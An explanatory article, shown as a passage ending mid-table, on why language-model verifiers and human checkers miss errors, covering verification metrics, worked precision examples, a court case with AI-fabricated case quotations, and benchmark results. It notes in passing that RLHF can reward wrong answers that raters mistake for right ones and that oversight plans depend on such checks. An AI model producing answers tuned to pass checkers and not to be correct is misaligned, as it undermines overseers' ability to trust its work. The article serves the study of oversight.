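# Why language models miss errors in each other's answers, and why people believe confident wrong ones

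## What checking an answer involves and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to questions and instructions. Its answers usually read well even when they are wrong, so they need checking. Sometimes a person checks them, but often a second language model does, because it is cheap and fast. Developers build such checks into the training of new models and into finished products. Both people and models miss some wrong answers. How many they miss, and why, matters for everyday use and for plans to keep more capable AI under human oversight, since many of those plans rely on people and models to check a model's work.

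In a California appeal, both checks failed on the same text. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, drafted briefs, had ChatGPT improve them, and ran the improved versions through other AI platforms to look for errors. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, identifies those platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were invented, according to the court's opinion, which is reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025). One passage quoted a real decision, *Schimmel v. Levin*, as stating a rule about repeated motions for summary judgment. The passage was in smooth legal prose and gave page numbers, but the decision never mentions summary judgment. The lawyer filed the briefs without reading the improved versions. The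 opposing lawyers, who had to answer the briefs, also seem to have noticed nothing until the court raised the matter.

### Marking one answer and choosing between two

The generator is the model that produces an answer. A verifier is a model that receives a question and one proposed answer, and labels the answer right or wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function V(x, r), which equals 1 when the verifier accepts response r to problem x and 0 when it rejects it. In that paper's experiments and those in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It has no reference answer, meaning a known correct answer to compare with. People who ask a model a question usually don't have one either.

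A judge scores answers or picks the better of two. If both answers are wrong, the judge still has to pick one, so a knockout tournament among ten wrong answers ends with a wrong winner even if the judge picks the better answer every time. If both are right, the judge has to choose on something other than correctness, such as clarity. Success at choosing between answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell whether a single answer is safe to act on, because comparing two answers doesn't set a standard that either has to meet.

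### The measures

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it marks as right, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it marks as wrong. Error recall is the share of wrong answers it catches, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. The same definitions apply to a human checker.

A verifier can score perfectly on either rate alone and still be useless. One that rejects everything has an error recall of 100%. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checking programs that language models had written to grade the work of AI agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, good or bad, and they accounted for roughly 88 to 96% of each model's false rejections. Zhou and colleagues guard against this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A verifier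 that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 50% on that measure.

Someone who wants to use the answers cares about something else, namely how many of the accepted answers are right. That share is the precision, and it depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. Let p be the generator's accuracy, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. A fraction pa of all answers is then right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so that

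precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus p. They designed it for resampling, in which the generator keeps producing new answers to a question until the verifier accepts one. As the number of permitted attempts grows, the accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the precision, so the gain estimates the most that resampling can add. In tests on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, the predicted gain tracked the real improvement, more closely with ten attempts per question than with three.

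Some algebra puts the gain in a more telling form:

gain = p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The gain is positive only if the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. However good the verifier is, the gain shrinks towards zero as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%, because fewer errors are left to remove.

"Positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. For Lu and colleagues and for Zhou and colleagues, a positive is an answer that the verifier accepts as correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. In research on error detection, a positive tends to be an item flagged as wrong. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for made-up citations, and its false positives are genuine citations that a tool wrongly flags. A false positive rate of 5% can therefore describe missed errors in one paper and false alarms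 in another. Precision also changes meaning, from the share of accepted answers that are right to the share of flagged items that are wrong. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion, and "precision" alone will mean the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Quantity | Name where positive = answer accepted as right | Name where positive = error found |
|---|---|---|
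| False acceptance rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| False rejection rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| Error recall | True negative rate | Recall, true positive rate or detection rate |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | Precision | Negative predictive value |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Negative predictive value | Precision |

### A worked example

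Suppose a generator gets 80% of questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 720 of the 800 right ones and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 820 accepted answers, 87.8% are right, which is 7.8 percentage points higher than without the verifier. These error rates are made up but plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

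Suppose a better generator is right 95% of the time, and its remaining errors are subtle enough that the same verifier accepts 80% of them. (Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger generators make.) Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 855 of the 950 right ones and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 95.5% right, about half a percentage point better than the generator's answers overall. Of the 105 answers the verifier flags as wrong, only ten are.

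Both the number of errors and how hard they are to spot changed between these cases. The middle column of the table isolates the effect of having fewer errors by pairing the better generator with a verifier that still catches half of them.

| Per 1,000 answers | 80% right, half of errors accepted | 95% right, half of errors accepted | 95% right, 80% of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 800 | 855 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
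| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 200 | 25 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Precision | 87.8% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Verifier gain | 7.8 points | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 100 of 180 | 25 of 120 | 10 of 105 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82% | 88% | 86.5% |

Gain falls mostly because there are fewer errors. In the middle column the verifier is still useful, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2.8%. With subtle errors it cuts the rate only to 4.5%. The last row shows how plain accuracy can mislead. The verifier in the right-hand column is nearly worthless, yet a larger share of its verdicts are correct than in the left-hand column. This is because most answers are now right and accepting a right answer counts as a correct verdict, so accepting every answer would score 95%.

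When errors are rare, even a modest false rejection rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. Kim and colleagues calculate this base-rate effect for citation checkers, assuming that 2% of the references a conference receives are bad, which they consider realistic. At that rate, only one in every six to ten flags from the best independent tools is correct, and fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive tools.

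*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI decides which flags its automatic code reviewer should show. A flag is worth showing if the chance that it is correct, times the benefit of catching the error, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. In the left-hand column of the table, the benefit of catching an error has to be about 1.8 times the effort of checking a flag, even if false alarms do no other harm. In the right-hand column, it has to be more than ten times the effort. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers will bypass a noisy tool.

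### Why people expect checking to be easier than solving

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve, and much of the hope that people place in verifiers comes from these. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 can try 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the 23rd prime number, 83. Someone who is given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply in an instant, but finding the factors is practically impossible, and RSA encryption relies on that difference. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, concludes that an unreliable AI generator is acceptable where checking is far easier than generating.

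Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. A completed grid needs 27 simple checks, one for each row, column and box, whereas filling it in can take a lot of trial and error. Lu and colleagues point out that the time needed to solve Sudoku grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while the time needed to check a solution grows only polynomially. The same holds for 3SAT, a logic problem in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every three-part condition in a list holds.

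In all of these problems the rules are explicit, and the question and answer together contain everything needed to apply them. Solving the problem requires a search, but checking an answer only requires working through a fixed list of tests, and a single failed test shows that the answer is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues argue similarly that writing a correct change to program code may take a broad search, while refuting a bad one may take only a few well-chosen tests.

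Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can also make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two results, and a thorough set of tests removes the need to read code line by line. Wei's conditions for a verifiable task include agreement on what a good answer is, quick checks that can run on many answers at once, and verdicts that closely match the quality of the answer. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, and for some, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes as much work as solving.

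Whether an answer is easy to check depends on what the checker has access to as well as on the task. Anyone with the law reports can check the invented quotations in *Noland* by opening the case and searching for the words, which is much quicker than finding a suitable precedent. A checker without the reports can judge only by how the citations look, and these looked right. Mixon explains the platforms' failure this way, though the explanation is inferred from the outcome.

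### Calibration, reward models and RLHF

Checkers often attach a degree of confidence to a verdict. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct are correct. To compute a common measure called the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Kim and colleagues treat a value below 0.05 as excellent and one above 0.2 as unreliable. A handful of answers can't show whether confidence is calibrated. In February 2026 OpenAI posted proofs for ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, as Scientific American reported. Within a week the company had concluded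 that its proof for problem 2, which it had first thought likely correct, was wrong, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). An occasional error is to be expected among six proofs that are each only probably correct, so it would take many such announcements to show overconfidence.

A well-calibrated verifier can still have a high error rate, as *E-valuator* (2025) points out for false alarms. Suppose a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 990 out of 1,000 answers a 0.5% chance of being right, and the other ten a 50% chance. About five answers in each group are then right. A user who rejects every answer rated below 1% would lose about half of the right answers, though they might expect to lose at most 1%.

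A reward model is a judge that developers build for training. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The comparisons don't separately record which answers are correct, so the reward model learns to favour correct answers only as far as the raters recognised and preferred them.

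In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the scores are less reliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. Training uses a reward model because it needs far more ratings than people could supply. For tasks with an answer key or a set of tests, developers can reward correct answers directly. For other tasks, training pushes the model towards answers that raters approve of, and a wrong answer that they would mistake for a right one can score just as high.

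## How well models catch errors in other models' answers

In 2024 the strongest language models missed most of the errors that experts could find in GPT-4's answers. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* by having 12 models check the answers in a test set called ReaLMistake. Newer models have overcome some of the weaknesses found in the study, but not all.

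### Missed errors in 2024

Earlier tests of error detection mostly used artificial tasks, such as sorting words, or looked for a single kind of error. Kamoi and colleagues wanted errors that resembled those in ordinary use and that experts could agree on, so they chose three tasks. In the first, a model writes a mathematics word problem and its solution while meeting several requirements, for example that the solution involves a linear equation. In the second, it checks every part of a claim against passages of evidence. In the third, it answers a factual question, or calls the question unanswerable if it contains a factual mistake. The tasks require only high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia.

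GPT-4 produced 420 responses and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, produced 480. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling them, and a second person checked each label. They found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's, much higher rates than in most everyday use.

The table gives results for GPT-4's responses. The first figure in each cell is error recall, and the second is the share of flagged responses that contained an error.

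| Checker | Writing word problems | Checking claims | Spotting unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82% / 100% | 96% / 96% | 86% / 95% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 48% / 94% | 6.8% / 100% | 11.5% / 80% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 60% / 89% | 12% / 95% | 13% / 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% / 95% | 39% / 78% | 26% / 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% / 73% | 83% / 62% | 79% / 65% |
| Flagging at random | 62% / 62% | 63% / 63% | 62% / 62% |

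The June 2023 version of GPT-4 accepted 93% of the faulty claim checks, which the same model had written. The experts' scores are rough because they come from only 35 responses per task, but the gap is far too wide for the small sample to explain.

Llama 2 70B caught far more errors than GPT-4, but it also raised far more false alarms. On claim checking, its figures imply that it flagged about 85% of the right responses and 83% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts didn't help separate right from wrong. GPT-4 flagged very little but was nearly always correct when it did. Across all 12 models, those that ranked higher on a public chatbot leaderboard raised fewer false alarms and caught fewer errors. The stronger models seem to have flagged a response only when they found a definite fault, and they missed most of the faults. The reasons involve their own ability and the mistakes that models share.

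Many of the models scored below random flagging on F1, the study's summary measure, which is the harmonic mean of the two figures in each cell. That comparison understates how well the strong models did. With 62% of responses wrong, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 77%, higher than any of the 12 models reached on GPT-4's responses. Verifier gain is more informative here. By the study's figures, discarding the answers that the June 2023 GPT-4 flagged would have raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by about 15 percentage points on the word problems and by less than two on the claim checks.

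Small changes to the prompt had large effects on some models. Averaged over models and tasks, error recall was 17% higher when the prompt asked the model to detect errors than when it asked whether the response was valid, although both prompts defined an error identically. Listing the "error" option first raised recall by 16% with the error-detection wording and 27% with the validity wording. These changes hardly affected the strong models, the ones that needed higher recall. Written instructions for checking step by step didn't consistently help either.

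Kamoi and colleagues also tried a majority vote among three open models, each answering four versions of the prompt. On claim checking, the vote caught 28% of GPT-4's errors, while the three models caught 83%, 44% and 17% separately. Two of the three caught fewer than half of the errors, and together they could outvote the third. Voting helps when each voter is right more often than not, but if three independent verifiers each catch 30% of errors, a majority catches only about 22%. In the experiment, only 62% of the answers the majority flagged were actually wrong, no better than random flagging.

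### Error recall in newer models

By late 2025 the best verifiers were catching most of the errors in much harder work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, most of which call for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 42% of the steps as wrong. They also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or cited a result without properly supporting it.

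Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers without giving them the official solutions. They report balanced accuracy, B, along with the harmonic mean, H, of the same two rates: the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. The rates themselves can be recovered from these scores, as the two roots of

x² − 2Bx + BH = 0

For GPT-4.1, released in 2025, B is 56.2% and H is 24.7%, which implies rates of 98% and 14%. Since weak verifiers in this test passed nearly every step, the 14% must be the share of wrong steps it caught. GPT-5's rates are 94% and 79%, so it caught at least 79% of the wrong steps. Verifiers sold in the same year therefore performed very differently on the competition proofs. Some models after GPT-4 still accepted almost every step, though the best ones no longer did.

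Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found similar error recall when models checked answers against source documents. They took questions with passages that answered them and had a model change one crucial fact throughout the passages, such as turning a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games into a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked every answer against the originals. Across the nine pairings of generator and verifier, the verifiers caught between 78% and 91% of the answers that adopted the false fact, but only about two thirds of answers that gave both the true version and the false one.

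GPT-4 had caught 7% of errors on ReaLMistake's claim-checking task, which also supplied the evidence. But a single planted contradiction is probably easier to find than a natural flaw in a model's reasoning about evidence, so the difference overstates the progress by an unknown amount. Still, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had missed most errors when given the evidence, while the 2026 models caught most of them.

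The newer models differ widely in how well they catch errors when they have no source to consult. Kim and colleagues asked 12 models to judge from memory whether bibliography entries were correct. Their collection contains 2,526 entries with 14 kinds of fault, including real authors paired with an invented title, titles that differ from a real one by one or two words, and entirely invented papers. The table shows results for six of the models on the larger of the collection's two main public parts.

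| Model, without database access | Faulty citations caught | Genuine citations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 60% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 are equally good at telling genuine citations from faulty ones by balanced accuracy, but they make opposite mistakes. Gemini accepted half of the faulty citations, the kind of mistake expected of a strong model in 2024, while GPT-5.1 flagged two in five genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many faulty citations as the Claude models, largely because it flagged most of the citations it checked. In 2024, a model's general strength was a fair guide to which kind of mistake it would make as a verifier. Now, at least for citations, someone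 choosing a verifier has to measure both how often it accepts faulty ones and how often it flags genuine ones.

Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's error recall from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false rejection rate from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match, although a paper missing from one database may be listed in another. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. Reminding them of their training cutoff date reduced these false alarms, mainly because the models then gave no verdict.

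### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier's explanation matters to anyone who has to fix the answer or decide whether a flagged error is real. Kamoi and colleagues read the verifiers' explanations for 20 of GPT-4's responses on each task. Open models' explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave better explanations but still made mistakes, especially on the word problems.

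The competition proofs allow a stricter version of this test, in which a verifier must also find the first wrong step. The scores below are balanced accuracies.

| Verifier | Is each step right? | Is the whole solution right? | Which step goes wrong first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B (open model from OpenAI) | 75.2% | 83.9% | 46.1% |
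| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |

All four verifiers did much better at judging whole solutions than at locating the first error. A verifier got credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it objected to any step, even a correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 86% of whole solutions correctly, but it located the first error in only about half of the flawed ones. A person who checked the step it named would often have found nothing wrong there, and might then have trusted the solution.

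Catching errors looked easier on older tests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to score mathematical steps reached 78.3 on finding the first error in ProcessBench, an earlier collection with weaker generators and mostly short final answers, but only 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' collection. A verifier's score on answers from older, weaker models is therefore a poor guide to how well it will check a stronger model's answers.

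A verifier can locate an error more easily when it has a text to compare the answer with. When the models in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment flagged an answer, they cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time. So models' explanations of errors, which were unreliable in 2024, have become fairly reliable when an answer contradicts a source, but models in 2025 were still often wrong about where a long argument fails.

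### Which false alarms are real

Measured false rejection rates depend on labels, which may be wrong or may cover fewer errors than the verifier was asked to find. In the experiment with altered passages, verifiers were asked to flag any factual error, but the labels recorded only whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood. If an answer avoided that falsehood but contained a different error, a verifier that caught the error was counted as raising a false alarm.

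One such answer was about how changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had affected lease reporting. It attributed an accounting rule to those changes, but according to the passages, the rule came from a different body. Grok correctly flagged the mistake, but the automatic scoring counted this as a false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh had a person review 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 of them the verifier had found another real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

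With no cases in 25, the true share could still be as high as about 12%. The sample was also chosen to show how the disagreements arise rather than how common they are, and only one person judged it. Even so, the verifiers' flags must have been correct more often than the published 78 to 94%. Three of the nine apparent misses the reviewer examined were not misses, so the labels distort recall too.

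People disagree about what counts as an error in a citation. A reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference is inaccurate, but some would not call it a hallucinated citation, and conferences have not settled the question. When Kim and colleagues rescored the citations that describe a real work inaccurately, a different verifier came first. Rankings on this task therefore depend partly on how the testers define an error.

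False alarms are still a significant problem, even with these corrections. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe the checking system at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Each of 21 verifiers looks for one type of failure, such as a false claim, undue praise or a response that breaks off early, and analysts review what it flags. On a test set of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original verifiers raised 4,002 flags, of which 24, or about one in 167, pointed to real failures. Each verifier flagged only about 8% of the cases on average, but real failures were far rarer.

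Records from the live system look similar, though the evidence is weaker. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the verifiers had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them. This shows how unstable the verdicts were, but not how many were false alarms, because the second model can also miss errors. The supplier once upgraded the model behind the verifier to improve its factual accuracy, and the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate.

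MagicSchool changed the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, chose a suitable model for each verifier, and ran many of the verifiers up to five times on the same response. A response now reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. If one run wrongly flags a good response 10% of the time, three independent runs will all do so 0.1% of the time. A failure that one run catches 95% of the time would still reach the queue 86% of the time. Runs of the same model on the same text are not independent, so the real reduction in flags is smaller, but the calculation shows why requiring agreement helped here when majority voting had failed on ReaLMistake. Requiring agreement removes flags, which is useful when most of them are false but harmful when most errors already go unflagged.

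After the changes, the verifiers raised 88 flags on the same test set, and 43 identified real failures. They also caught all 570 severe failures in a second set, which the company had written to be unmistakable. Neither result shows much about how well they catch subtle errors. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were cut-off or badly formed responses, which a reader would notice at a glance. All 20 flags from the verifier that looks for incomplete answers were false. The company achieved its aim of making its analysts' queue worth reading, but a teacher can't conclude from this that a response without a flag is accurate.

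### Judging work without an answer key

Some of the work people hope to give models has no agreed right answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart and was still strongly confident after the discussion.

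The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and guessing would score about 50%. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only Fable 5 could be distinguished from chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

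The human figure for comparison is an estimated 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in the relevant discussion, and checked which proposal scored higher. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These figures apply only to pairs selected for a clear difference. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, so most pairs had no expert consensus for a model to match.

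It is also unclear how well the experts chose. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. One commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The test measures how well a model predicts what experienced people will prefer after a short reading, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better.

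However, some of the models' failures were systematic. Changing the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the sensitivity to order that Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 is still present. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, this implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

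Models do far better at a related task in which they can see experimental results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another, which a separate coding model carried out. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each problem with less than half the computing power (an estimated advantage of 2.3 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). A model that designs a poor experiment in this test can see the result and try something else, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a plan from the description alone.

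## Why a verifier's own ability limits what it can catch

A verifier that has no reference answer can either solve the problem again and compare results, or follow the given solution and look for an incorrect step. Both methods depend on the verifier's own skill at the task, but they tend to produce opposite mistakes.

### Solving again and following the argument

Take the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Its area is half the absolute value of

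0(1 − 3) + (−1)(3 − 0) + 3(0 − 1) = 0 − 3 − 3 = −6

which is 3. The question comes from MT-Bench, a popular test set for chatbots, for which GPT-4 wrote the reference answers. GPT-4 chose the right formula and put in the right numbers, but it worked out (−1)(3 − 0) as 3 instead of −3. The sum then came to zero, and GPT-4 concluded that the three points lie on a line. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they examined, all to mathematics and reasoning questions, were wrong or inconsistent.

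Suppose a verifier receives the right answer, 3, and checks it by solving the problem itself. If it makes the same mistake as GPT-4, it gets 0 and rejects the right answer. Mistakes in solving the problem mostly cause false rejections. They cause a false acceptance only when the verifier gets the same wrong answer as the generator, which is more likely if the two models are similar.

GPT-4's solution uses the right formula and the right numbers, and a triangle with no area does have its corners on a line. The only mistake is one wrong sign, and everything after it is consistent with that sign. A verifier that checks only whether each sentence fits the one before will accept the solution. To catch the error, it has to redo the multiplication or test the conclusion in some other way. For example, it could check whether all three points lie on the line where both coordinates are equal. (0, 0)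 and (3, 3) do, but (−1, 1) does not.

Real verifiers fail in both ways. Zhou and colleagues read the reasoning that verifiers wrote before their verdicts and found that they worked out their own answers for comparison. These answers were wrong more often on harder problems. A proof often has no final result to compare, so the verifier has to follow the argument. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. In one case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and endorsed it. In another, the proof skipped part of a case analysis, and the model invented the missing justification and passed the proof as complete. Both failures were common in all the models tested.

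### Hard problems and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues measured how verification depends on the problem, the generator and the verifier. Their 12 benchmarks contain 2,347 math problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, along with 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning from text. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, both generated and verified answers. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average success rate of all 15 models as the measure of how easy a problem was. Each verifier then checked eight answers per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible. An answer counted as right if its final result was right, even if the reasoning was faulty.

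Problem difficulty mainly affected how verifiers judged right answers. They accepted more right answers as problems got easier, while the share of wrong answers they caught followed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change in acceptance largely to mistakes in re-solving the problem. They had another model check the verifiers' reasoning in cases where a right answer was rejected, and on hard problems it found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of those cases. Most of these rejections therefore had some other cause, unless the checking model overlooked many mistakes. Re-solving may also explain why verifiers still caught wrong answers on hard problems, because a verifier that has reached a wrong result will still usually disagree with a wrong answer and reject it.

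The generator's strength mainly affected how many wrong answers the verifier accepted. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems on which every generator gave at least one wrong answer, so the stronger model's errors didn't simply come from harder problems. If a generator is right 80% of the time, a verifier that rejects only 17% of wrong answers would raise accuracy by less than three percentage points, even if it accepted every right answer.

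Weak generators often contradict themselves or make mistakes that show on the surface. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, so its solution is coherent but the result is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had a model count surface errors, the count fell as generators got stronger.

Some strong generators also check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They suggest this is why having the same model check again adds so little. Self-checking could also make the remaining errors harder for other verifiers to find, because the generator has already fixed the easy ones. But this can't fully explain the drop from 68% to 17%, since Zhou and colleagues appear to have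 run Qwen3 with its extended reasoning switched off.

A weaker generator can therefore gain more from a verifier than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points. The effect was smaller over whole subject areas, where filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

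Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying, but the relationship was less simple when the problems were separated by difficulty.

| Problems | Average success rate of the 15 models | Balanced accuracy as the verifier gets better at solving |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, rises at first and levels off around 65%; in the other two areas, hardly changes |
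| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once the verifier's own success rate passes about 90% |

On hard problems in reasoning from text, verifiers did worse than chance. A stronger verifier is not always worth its price. GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and on answers from strong generators. In these cases, the gain from either verifier was about ten points at most.

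Larger verifiers don't reliably accept fewer wrong answers either. Lu and colleagues compared 21 models as verifiers and found that larger ones consistently rejected fewer right answers. In several model families, though, the larger ones accepted more wrong answers, especially when a model from the same family had written them.

The plateau at 65% applies to the models in this experiment, most of which date from 2024, and "hard" meant hard for those models. GPT-5 caught at least 79% of the wrong steps in Pandit and colleagues' competition proofs, so the limit is higher for newer verifiers. But generators have improved too, and verifiers now have to find the errors that newer generators still make.

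### Questions the verifier cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on questions it could answer with its verdicts on questions it couldn't, because an average over all questions can hide where a judge fails. They used 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected reference answers and 160 new questions on business and finance, such as how a telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six models produced 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response using the reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the responses.

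The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that always agrees with the experts scores 1, and one that agrees no more often than chance scores 0. The table shows results for grading one response at a time.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, its own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human-written reference |
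|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

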